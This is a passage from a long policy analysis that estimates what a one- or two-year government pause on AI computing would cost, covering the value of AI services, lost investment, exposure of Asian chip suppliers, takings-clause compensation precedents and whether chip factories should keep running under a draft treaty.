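Spending also doesn't measure how much a service is worth to its users. A company might pay $1,000 a year for an AI assistant that saves an employee 30 hours, worth $80 each. Without the assistant, the company would save $1,000 but lose $2,400 worth of work. Sales figures would also miss the loss to people who use free versions. In some cases, spending is more than the tools are worth, because companies also pay for AI tools that they are still testing and have not found much use for.

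Firms that have rebuilt their work around AI would lose the most. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on reorganization, data and integration, and their measured productivity can fall before it rises. A pause could come just after a company had spent this money and before it had earned it back.

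A company that had replaced 60 of its 100 customer service workers with an AI system could answer only 40 percent of customers' questions when the system stopped, until it hired and trained new people. A company that had replaced five of its 100 could answer 95 percent and would still have managers who remembered the old procedures. By the second year of a pause, the first company might have recovered most of its capacity, but it would then have to decide whether to reorganize again when the system came back.

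AI's measured effects on the whole economy have been modest so far. In *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, 葛 (2026) reports that Deniz Igan, head of world economic studies in the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) research department, said in October that AI was mainly raising demand, through investment and exports. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, says in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that about 40 percent of the world's jobs are exposed to AI but that it has had no apparent impact on the job market. She also cites IMF research in Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations, so some firms there may already be hiring fewer of the people they would need in a pause.

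In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026), the IMF estimated that AI could raise US and global activity by 0.3 percent in 2026 if it began to deliver its promised benefits. For the United States, that would be around $100 billion, or twice OpenAI's revenue. This is a reasonable low estimate of what a year of AI services is worth. A high estimate could count the full $250 billion of AI GDP as services and assume that users value them at three times that amount, or $750 billion. Usage has grown since 2025, so the value could be higher still.

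Most of this loss would be avoidable if governments let data centers keep serving existing models.

### How much investment would stop?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to Senate testimony by West (2026). They expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. The research firm TS Lombard estimates that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will be $800 billion in 2026, and that the United States will account for more than 80 percent of it (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). That makes the American share at least $640 billion, about 2 percent of U.S. GDP.

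Forecasts for later years are higher. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft from March, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated that the 200 gigawatts American developers might add by 2032 would cost $8.2 trillion in total, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year, based on a cost of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus. Investment in American railroads averaged 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and investment in telecommunications averaged 0.8 percent during the boom of 1996 to 2003.

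His later paper for the Brookings Institution raises the total above $10 trillion for 2025 to 2032, about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Both estimates may be too high. Hindustan Times reported that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned American projects credible. If developers spent 35 percent of the $10 trillion, the yearly average would be about 1.3 percent of GDP, less than they are spending now.

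Economists disagree about how much this investment adds to American growth. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all of the growth in the last quarter of 2025 to it and says that without data centers "We’d basically be in a recession right now", according to Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*. Other estimates are much lower:

| Source | Estimated effect on the US economy |
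|---|---|
| The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* | GDP 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than if spending had followed its earlier trend |
| PIMCO's *The economics of AI scale* | About 0.5 percentage points of growth in the first half of 2025 |
| Morgan Stanley, cited by Dolan, in *AI and gravity defying US GDP* | Up to 0.4 percentage points through 2025 and 2026, from data center construction and power generation |
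| Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* | Over 1 percentage point, including extra spending by people whose shares have risen |

The estimates cover different periods and kinds of spending, and they treat imports differently. The Economic Policy Institute calls the import share an open question.

Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company imports a $62,000 accelerator, statisticians add $62,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of a new campus's cost. If companies imported all the hardware and bought everything else at home, only a third of the $640 billion, or about $213 billion, would be American output. The share is probably higher, since part of an accelerator's price pays for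 design work in the United States.

Stopping AI investment would reduce output by more than that investment now adds to growth, because its contribution to growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. If companies spent $640 billion again next year, AI investment would add nothing to growth, but the builders would still have their jobs. If spending fell to zero, all the domestic production it pays for would stop.

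Construction could continue during a pause on computing. A company that expected its machines to restart in a year might finish its buildings and delay only the chips. A company would be more likely to halt everything if its lenders withdrew or it doubted the restart date.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Imports don't reduce the loss for the world as a whole, because American imports are another country's output. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI processors and assemble many of the servers, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. A large part of the loss from a worldwide halt would therefore fall on these two economies.

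South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Not all of that growth came from AI, but the country's dependence on AI is already visible in its stock market, where a sell-off in AI shares on October 13 lowered the main index by 5.5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

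A pause would hurt the rest of Asia too. Malaysia and Thailand also supply AI hardware, and the IMF raised its growth forecasts for both, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. World trade in AI goods grew 29 percent between 2023 and 2025, compared with 8.3 percent for all trade, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

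A rough calculation shows why Taiwan is the most exposed. Hardware would account for two-thirds of the world's $800 billion of spending, or about $530 billion. If Taiwan and South Korea each earned a fifth of that, each would receive about $107 billion. Taiwan's economy is roughly a thirtieth the size of America's, so losing all of that income would cut its output by about a tenth. South Korea's economy is about twice as large as Taiwan's, so the same loss would cut its output by about 5 percent. The one-fifth shares are assumptions, and the loss would also depend on whether governments let chipmakers keep producing and who bought the chips.

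### What the IMF expects from a fall in AI shares

In October 2026 the IMF modeled what would happen if AI failed to deliver the productivity that investors expected. It assumed that American share prices would fall by 20 percent and that borrowing would become considerably harder. 葛 reports that by 2028, output would be below the IMF's main forecast by 1.1 percent worldwide, 1.8 percent in the United States and 1.7 percent in Asia. The scenario is not a forecast, and an IMF official said the drop would probably not cause a global recession.

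News reports of the scenario differ on the size of the loss. 凤凰网 puts the fall in world growth at up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028, while Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) says that a decline in AI investment could reduce world GDP by 0.4 percent. The lower figure may come from a narrower scenario. It matches the loss in an October 2025 IMF scenario that assumed a moderate fall in AI shares.

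The IMF has become more worried about debt since October 2025, when its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said a bust was unlikely to become a systemic crisis because he did not see large links through debt, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. A year later, Georgieva wrote that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds had risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. AI-linked assets now make up a large part of both the stock and credit markets, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks the possible damage from fragile financing is much harder to assess than the effects of lower wealth and investment.

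### Would an ordered pause be like a crash?

In a crash, investors decide that AI is worth less than they had thought. An ordered pause would delay AI profits but give investors little reason to change their estimates of how large those profits will eventually be. At a discount rate of 10 percent, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year reduces their value today by about 9 percent. If companies whose value depends on AI made up half the stock market, a one-year delay would lower the whole market by around 5 percent, a quarter of the fall in the IMF's scenario.

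That calculation assumes that investors believe the end date, that companies survive until then, and that newer chips don't make the idle machines obsolete. If investors doubted any of this, shares could fall as far as in a crash, or further. Investors might also expect stricter rules afterward if the pause followed an alarming incident.

Users would do much worse in a pause than in a crash, because nearly all the computing would disappear at once. After a crash, lenders or new owners could keep the data centers running, and customers might get cheaper AI services. The IMF's figures therefore leave out the loss of services.

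Suppliers would have more reason to wait during a pause than after a crash. A builder who expected work to resume in a year could keep experienced staff, and a customer could keep its data and procedures ready. After a crash, neither would know whether demand would return.

### What other people and industries would gain

A pause would free some resources that now go to AI, most clearly electricity. The 403 very large American data centers mentioned earlier use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, worth about $5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour, and idling them would save at most that much. Other customers might save far more through lower electricity prices, but mostly at the expense of power plant owners.

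Phone and laptop makers would gain from cheaper memory. They compete with data centers for it, and once data centers stopped buying, memory makers would have spare capacity. Switching production lines to different kinds of memory takes time, so prices might not fall much in the first few months. As with electricity, some of the buyers' savings would come out of the sellers' profits.

Construction workers could move to other projects if those projects were hiring. In March, the IMF (2026) described a "two-speed" American expansion in which AI was growing quickly while construction, manufacturing and industries that depend on interest rates fell behind. An electrician who left a data center might therefore have to wait until interest rates fell and homebuilders started hiring.

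A pause could help bring interest rates down. In another of the IMF's October scenarios, AI spending continues while hardware runs short. American inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028 as a result, and the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points more than it otherwise would. Stopping the spending would relieve some of this pressure. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had already begun raising rates by October, so both would have some room to cut.

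Investors could also put their money into other things. West warns that the large flow of capital into AI may be undermining other innovation, and PIMCO found that American investment outside AI was stagnant or shrinking in 2025. Investors would move much of the money to other uses within a few years, but in the first year of a pause, frightened investors might prefer to hold cash or government bonds.

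### A low and a high estimate

The table shows estimates of what a one-year pause would cost the United States, whose economy produces about $32 trillion a year. The wealth figures are based on the assumptions that American households own about $60 trillion of shares, directly or through funds, and that they spend 2 or 3 cents less per year for each dollar of wealth they lose.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
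|---|---|---|
| AI services | Worth $100 billion to users | $250 billion of services, worth three times that: $750 billion |
| Investment | Half of $640 billion stops, a third of that is US output, and half of the workers and equipment find other uses: $53 billion | All $640 billion stops, half is US output, and none of the workers and equipment find other uses: $320 billion |
| Household spending | Shares fall 5 percent, and spending falls 2 cents per dollar lost: $60 billion | Shares fall 20 percent, and spending falls 3 cents per dollar lost: $360 billion |
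| Electricity saved | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
| Total | About $210 billion | About $1.4 trillion |
| Share of US output | 0.7 percent | 4.5 percent |

The value of AI services accounts for more than half of the gap. If they were worth only $100 billion in the high case too, the total would be about $775 billion, or 2.4 percent of output. The drop in stock prices and the fraction of investment that stops matter less.

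The two middle rows of the high estimate total $680 billion, or 2.1 percent of output. That is close to the 1.8 percent American loss in the IMF's scenario, which suggests that those assumptions are not extreme. The table leaves out further job losses as businesses lose customers, and any help from governments and central banks. Some of the $750 billion would not appear in GDP statistics, because it includes benefits that users don't pay for.

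The table also leaves out costs after the pause ends, which could continue for years. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade. If the same were true of the United States and a pause started that decade a year late, output would be about half a percent lower in each of ten years than it would have been without the pause. The total loss would be 5 percent of one year's output, or about $1.6 trillion at the economy's present size, though the first year's loss overlaps with the services already counted in the table.

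In the IMF's optimistic October scenario, AI eventually raises world output by nearly 1 percent above the main forecast. By the same reasoning, delaying that gain by a year would cost the United States only about $320 billion. The main forecast may already include some gains from AI, which would explain part of the difference from Georgieva's figure.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates that current investment is consistent with between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional growth by 2030. At the top of that range, a one-year delay would cost more than half of a year's output, far more than any estimate in the table. Growth that fast would require AI systems much more capable than today's, the kind a pause is meant to delay.

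## Would governments have to compensate the owners?

Under American law, a government that only ordered registered sites to stop computing would probably owe the owners nothing. If it moved the accelerators to its own warehouse, it would probably have to pay something. The owner of the example site would lose billions of dollars either way. Courts would take years to decide, and a neocloud could default within about three months, so only legislatures could provide help in time.

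### Seizing property and restricting its use

US law matters most because much of the world's AI hardware is in the United States. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a government that seizes or occupies property must pay for it, even if the occupation is brief. If it only restricts how owners use their property, it usually owes them nothing unless the restriction goes "too far".

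Courts decide whether a regulation goes too far by using a test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about building above New York's Grand Central Terminal. They weigh how much the owner loses, how much the rule interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The justices admitted in their opinion that they had never managed to develop a "set formula", but said a court may more readily find a taking when the government physically invades the property.

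### Mines, land and wartime orders

The closest precedent for a pause is an order that closed American gold mines during the Second World War. In October 1942 the War Production Board gave the mines 60 days to stop work, mainly hoping that miners would move to copper mines. The board exempted small mines and let owners maintain their buildings, machinery and tunnels, but it soon barred owners from selling certain equipment without permission. It lifted the order nearly 33 months after issuing it.

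The owners sued, and the government estimated that it might owe them $30 million to $60 million. They lost in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958, reproduced by FindLaw). The majority held that the government had never occupied or used the mines, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful wartime regulation, even though fewer miners than hoped had gone to the copper mines. Justice John Harlan dissented, arguing that the government had got all it wanted from the mines by having them completely shut. In his view, compensation should not depend on whether officials had formally taken possession of the site. His argument would apply well to a pause, whose purpose is also to keep machines from running.

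Coal mine operators did better. In 1943 the government seized mines and ran them to prevent a national strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pewee Coal* (1951) that the seizure was a taking. But Pewee Coal received only the part of its operating loss that the lower court attributed to government control, mainly from higher wages. An owner whose accelerators the government seized might likewise win the case but recover only part of its losses.

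Two later cases concerned temporary limits on land use. In *First English* (1987) the court held that if a restriction amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if the restriction is later repealed. So if a pause were a taking, ending it early would reduce what the government owed but not eliminate it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking and returned to judging each case on its facts, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002).

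The Tahoe majority reasoned that land recovers its value once a ban ends, although it thought bans of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, accepted that an ordinary delay in deciding how land may be used is not a taking, but he thought the Tahoe ban went well beyond an ordinary delay. The majority's reasoning is weaker for accelerators than for land. In the middle case of the earlier rent model, a two-year pause eliminates 54 percent of a new machine's lifetime rent, which the owner cannot recover after the pause ends.

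### What courts made of pandemic closures

Businesses that governments closed during the Covid-19 pandemic have mostly lost their claims for compensation. A Michigan gym owner sought compensation after the governor closed gyms for six months. The state's court of appeals ruled that the closure was not a taking because it was temporary and the property still had value, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*. Michigan's Supreme Court declined to hear the shutdown cases in 2024, with two justices dissenting, according to Michigan Public's *Mich. Supreme Court sides with state in COVID-19 shutdown cases* (2024). The US Supreme Court declined to review the gym's case in June 2025, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Will Not Review Michigan Takings Case Stemming From COVID Shutdowns* (2025).

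An emergency does not give governments complete immunity. In a case about Ohio's closures, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that acting to protect the public defeats any takings claim, inversecondemnation (2022) reported. The court then applied the usual test and still found no taking. A California appeals court agreed with business owners that the closures had been unexpected, but it looked for a loss of at least 85 percent of the property's value. It also compared the closures to the wartime gold mine order, according to JD Supra.

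Landlords have had more success. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted residential evictions nationwide for nearly a year. The Federal Circuit appeals court ruled in 2024 that landlords could sue over this as a physical taking, because the order made them keep tenants they had a right to remove. The court declined to reconsider in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2025), even though the CDC had probably exceeded its legal powers. The Justice Department has since dropped its effort to reverse the ruling, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*. The landlords still have to prove their case and their losses.

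### An order, a seal and a government store

An order to switch off the machines but leave them with their owner restricts their use. The example site's owner would probably lose less than California's 85 percent. In the middle case, a two-year pause costs the owner about $15 billion on the equipment and $1 billion on the building, or 40 percent of the site's $40 billion cost. If Burry is right that chips have a three-year economic life, new equipment would lose 76 percent of its lifetime rent, which is still less than 85 percent. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court also suggested that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. The government probably wouldn't have to pay compensation for a one-year order. The outcome for a two-year order is less certain, because no court has considered equipment that becomes obsolete so quickly.

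The government could also argue that it owes nothing because it was stopping a public nuisance, which nobody ever had a right to create. That argument might work for a training run that experts considered dangerous, but it would be harder to make about machines answering customers' questions with an existing model.

A sealed site might have inspectors present at all hours, which could count as a physical taking. In *Cedar Point*, the court found such a taking where California had let union organizers enter farms for three hours a day on up to 120 days a year. However, Roberts wrote that governments may make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a permit, license or registration, and he cited inspections of nuclear material as an example. A pause law could therefore make inspection a condition of registering each site.

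Smith doubts in *Inspections, Exceptions, and Expectations* that the ruling leaves inspection programs as safe as the majority suggested. An owner could argue that permission to keep its own computers is not a benefit for which the government may demand something in return. But if the owner won only on this point, compensation might cover just the inspectors' access and the space they used, which are worth far less than the lost computing.

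Sealing the data centers might itself count as a seizure if officials controlled every door and breaker. During the war, the government froze privately held stocks of silk until it was ready to requisition them, and a court held that the freeze was a taking, according to vLex's *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*. That account comes from the lower-court gold mine ruling, which the Supreme Court later reversed. The silk also differs from idle accelerators because the government wanted to acquire it.

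Owners would have their strongest claim to compensation if the government moved their accelerators into its own storage. The Supreme Court has held that requiring raisin growers to set aside part of their crop was a taking, even though a limit on sales with the same economic effect might not have been. For a temporary seizure, courts often award the rent the property would have earned. Under the earlier rent model, that would be $14 billion to $57 billion for the example site over two years, depending on the starting price. The government could reply that a lawful order had already made the machines impossible to rent, so removing them cost the owner little more. This argument would be stronger if the order to switch off came first and applied to everyone.

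Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause as a way to consolidate American chips under their draft treaty. Because the treaty would mainly move chips from smaller clusters, the owners of those clusters could have a better claim to compensation than the largest technology companies.

### Germany's reactors

In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, and state authorities ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. The utility RWE challenged the order for its two reactors at Biblis. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order was unlawful, partly because officials had not given RWE a proper hearing, and Germany's highest administrative court let that ruling stand. RWE then sought €235 million in damages. Two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, lost their first damages cases in 2016 because they had not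 challenged the orders when they received them.

By then parliament had made the closures permanent, with the last reactors due to shut by the end of 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that this was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. But it required compensation for some unused rights to generate electricity and for certain investments made after parliament had extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Germany settled with four companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion.

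Most of that money was for a permanent policy and the investments it had stranded, so it is a poor guide to what a temporary pause would cost. The case, which took ten years to resolve, suggests that a government should give owners a hearing before it orders a shutdown, and that it may owe more to companies it had recently encouraged to invest.

### Foreign investors and Chinese owners

As a foreign investor, Vattenfall could also take Germany to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an option German companies lacked. It claimed more than €4 billion and dropped the case as part of the settlement. Many countries have signed investment treaties that allow such claims. An investor usually argues that the government expropriated its property without paying, treated it worse than local companies, or broke a specific promise that had persuaded it to invest.

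Whether a data center's owner could bring a claim under a treaty depends on the owner's nationality and the site's location. The United States has no treaty with Japan that allows investors to bring such claims, so SoftBank could not directly bring one over SB Energy's American sites. A South Korean investor could bring a claim under the US–Korea trade agreement, but either government can invoke its "essential security," and the arbitrators must then accept that defense. Claims may be more likely in smaller countries that promised power and tax breaks to attract foreign data centers. Countries that agreed to a pause by treaty could prevent many of these disputes by including a ban on claims over measures the treaty required.

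In China, the constitution and Civil Code provide for compensation when the state expropriates or requisitions private property. It is less clear whether owners would be compensated for an order to stop work. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, an agency can withdraw a valid permit in the public interest when circumstances change, but it must compensate for the resulting property losses. A data center owner could claim compensation under this law if the government imposed the pause by withdrawing a permit. If the order was illegal, the State Compensation Law covers only the necessary running costs of a closed business, not its lost profits.

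The Chinese government closed Bitcoin mines in 2021 without setting up a national compensation program, which is a discouraging precedent for data center owners. But local governments and state companies own or finance many Chinese data centers, so the state would bear part of the loss from a pause whatever the courts decided.

### Paying for idleness

Governments sometimes pay owners for idle capacity without a court order. From 2016, Germany moved eight power plant units that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, into a paid reserve. The units had a combined capacity of 2.7 gigawatts, and each had to stay available for four years before closing permanently. The estimated cost was €230 million a year for seven years, or about €85 million a year for each gigawatt. In 2021, Germany separately agreed to pay lignite companies up to €4.35 billion for closing their remaining plants. Germany brought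 five of the reserve units back into regular use when Russia cut gas supplies in 2022.

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers annual rent to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land, usually for 10 to 15 years. In recent years it has spent about $1.8 billion a year on roughly 25 million acres, or around $70 an acre. In its general sign-ups, farmers compete for places, and the government considers both the rent they ask and the environmental benefit. Governments pausing AI could not choose the cheapest offers this way, because they would have to include nearly every large site.

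Both programs pay owners regularly to keep something out of production, which suits a pause whose length may change. The table compares regular payments with other forms of support for the example site over two years, using the middle case for falling rents.

| Form of support | Approximate cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | $15 billion | The government must guess the pause's length and the chips' later value |
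| Yearly standby fee | $250 million to $8.7 billion a year | The bill grows if the pause continues |
| Purchase of the chips | $28 billion, with perhaps $13 billion back on resale | The government bears the fall in value |
| Loan guarantee | Up to $10 billion if the equipment loans default | Most of the benefit goes to lenders |
| Debt moratorium | No public money, but $4.7 billion of extra interest owed | Lenders wait for their money |

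Buying the chips would make custody simple, since the owner would no longer have a claim to them. The government could not easily lower the price by announcing the pause first, because American courts generally ignore a fall in value that the government's own project caused. It could recover much more of the price by reselling the chips if chipmakers also stopped production.

### The price of a standby fee

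A standby fee could cover some or all of the owner's yearly cost of $8.7 billion. The cheapest version would cover only minimum power charges, insurance, key staff and the restart, which come to about $250 million a year. This would keep the machines in good condition but would not stop the owner from defaulting. Adding interest would raise the fee to about $2.5 billion, or $5,500 per accelerator. Adding depreciation as well would raise it to the full $8.7 billion, nearly 90 times what Germany paid for each gigawatt in its lignite reserve.

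The middle version seems the most sensible. If the government also suspended principal payments and loan tests, $2.5 billion a year per site would let a solvent owner survive the pause, while shareholders would still bear the loss of value. Even so, one site would cost more than the annual rent for the whole Conservation Reserve Program. Ten such sites would cost $25 billion a year, or about $190 per American household.

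Taxpayers would not have to bear the whole fee, because the government could treat it as an advance and recover it from owners after the restart. Recovering $5 billion over four years would mean charging owners about 31 cents, before interest, for every hour each accelerator ran, or 13 percent of a $2.40 hourly rent. The charge would be harder to collect if newer chips had pushed rents down by then, and a bankrupt owner might never pay.

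Customers using the permitted computing could also pay part of the cost. Under the earlier 90 percent cut, the example site had 350 racks for commercial use. If their chips each rented at the B200's November price of $9.52 an hour, the racks would bring in about $2.1 billion a year before running costs, nearly enough to cover the middle fee. The eight commercial racks left after a 99 percent cut would bring in only about $48 million.

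### Emergency credit

Loans could reach companies faster than a new compensation program. The Federal Reserve can lend in emergencies if the Treasury approves, but only through programs open to many borrowers, and it cannot lend to insolvent ones. In 2020 Congress set aside $454 billion, mainly to cover losses on such lending. A similar program could help data center owners that were financially sound before the pause. It would do less for a neocloud already close to default, because another loan would add to debts it might never repay.

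A legislature could also make lenders wait for repayment. During the Depression, Minnesota gave homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure but required them to pay a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1934. A standby fee that covered interest could similarly compensate lenders during a pause. Without it, a two-year suspension of all payments on the example site's $28 billion of debt would leave the owner owing about $32.7 billion, and lenders might bring takings claims of their own.

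### Is compensation fair?

Owners built these data centers legally, often with encouragement from governments that wanted the investment. A pause would protect everyone, but without compensation a small group would bear much of the cost. The Michigan gym made this argument, complaining that the state had put the cost of its orders "squarely upon the shoulders of private businesses", according to Justia's *The Gym 24/7 Fitness Llc V State Of Michigan*. The law review article *Economic Liberty Takings* likewise argues that property rights limit a state's power to close businesses without paying them.

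Echeverria (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Takings Clause*, argued that courts should reject such claims under established precedent, and courts have mostly rejected those over business closures. Another argument against compensation is practical: a government that had to pay every business it closed might hesitate to act in an emergency, when delay could lead to deaths.

AI companies have a weaker claim to sympathy than gyms did, because they had more warning. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI once said superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Companies whose leaders saw such dangers could have expected governments to respond. Investors who bought CoreWeave's bonds at yields near 18 percent also demanded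 a high return for the risk of losing their money. A retired worker whose pension fund had lent to a data center landlord probably knew much less about the risk.

A promise of full payment could also encourage overbuilding. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of losing $15 billion to a two-year pause should count that as an expected cost of $1.5 billion and build only if the site still looks profitable. If the government promises to cover the loss, the developer can ignore it, and every extra site makes a pause more expensive to order. Farm payments may have had a similar effect. The economist JunJie Wu estimated in 2000 that for every 100 acres the Conservation Reserve Program retired in the central United States, farmers began planting about 20 acres elsewhere, though other economists disputed his method.

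A law could limit this by covering only machines installed before a fixed date and basing the fee on their depreciated cost instead of the profits owners hoped to earn. If lawmakers announced a future cutoff, developers would have a reason to install as many accelerators as possible before then.

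## Should chip factories keep running during a pause?

If chip factories kept running while data centers were idle, and production kept growing at its recent rate, the world would have about 11 times as much AI computing capacity after two years. Stopping the factories would prevent that, but they are slow to restart and also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. The most practical choice is probably to cap the output of AI chips and use the factories' spare capacity for other products.

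### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds many processors at once. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory while machines add and etch its layers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers.

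TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators, accounted for 68 percent and smartphones for 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The South Korean company SK hynix has almost half the HBM market, according to the bank Nomura (Mediafax, *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*, 2026). In October, SK hynix said its HBM and DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026).

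Advanced packaging then joins the processors to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is one of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. Industry estimates put its capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) projects slower growth, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. It also reports that wafers made in Arizona have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

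Each package then goes through testing, which reportedly takes three to four times as long for Nvidia's Blackwell chips as for the previous generation. Finally, server makers mount the packages on boards and assemble the racks.

Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At the October rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of equipment a year, enough to fill about 15 example sites.

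### Article VI of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each chip until it was installed at a declared site. Under Article VI of their draft treaty, monitoring would begin in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. If the treaty's technical body could not track a factory's chips, that factory would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track them.

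Under the article, members could normally sell chips to one another, with tracking, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every government on the treaty's executive council. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new chips for many years.

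The council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. The cap would allow owners to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but it would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

Barnett thinks new AI chips would be much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues say governments could ban all production of AI chips if tracking failed. They prefer to let production continue because people could use the new chips for permitted work. That reason is much weaker in a soft pause, when nearly every new chip would go straight into storage.

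### Carrying on and storing the chips

The factories would be easiest to manage if they kept running. Workers would keep their jobs, suppliers would keep their orders, and production would not be delayed when the pause ended. Storing the chips would also be cheap. At the earlier estimate of about $75 million a year for one site's accelerators, a year of Nvidia's output would cost a little over $1 billion a year to store.

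Keeping the factories running would require someone to spend $430 billion a year on machines that nobody could use. Cloud companies would have lost much of their AI income, and neoclouds would be defaulting. Governments could buy the chips, but they would be paying for the hardware overhang, the unused computing capacity that becomes available when a pause ends.

A cheaper variation would be to store the processors before packaging. The factories that make them could keep running without anyone paying for memory or server assembly. The stored processors also could not all come into use at once, because they would have to be packaged first. At constant packaging capacity, two years' worth would take two years to package, even if the packaging plants did nothing else.

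### Carrying on under a cap

A cap that only let owners replace old chips would allow a small fraction of normal production. If the world's stock of AI computing normally grows to 3.3 times its size in a year, an estimate discussed below, that year's production adds 2.3 times the original stock. If machines last six years, replacing a sixth of them each year would take only about 7 percent of normal output. Idle machines hardly wear out, so owners might need even less.

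Most AI production lines would therefore stand idle under such a cap. But engineers could keep one line of each kind running to preserve their skills, give suppliers some orders, and make spare parts for the restart.

### Turning the factories to other products

A factory can make phone processors and accelerators on the same equipment if both use the same generation of manufacturing technology. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple already dominate TSMC's most advanced capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in a call that the company also moves capacity between generations and is converting some of its older equipment to newer processes (transcribed in *台积电法说会*, 张, 2026).

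TSMC would struggle to find enough customers for its other chips. If accelerators bring in half of its revenue, sales of everything else would have to double to make up the loss. Phone and computer makers could order more of their existing designs, but they could not sell twice as many devices just because chips were available. Wei said that expensive components were hurting consumer markets, so lower prices would help a little.

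Memory factories would probably adapt more easily. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK hynix's customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and phone and laptop makers are short of ordinary memory. But operators of idle data centers would stop buying ordinary memory too, so the shortage could soon become a surplus.

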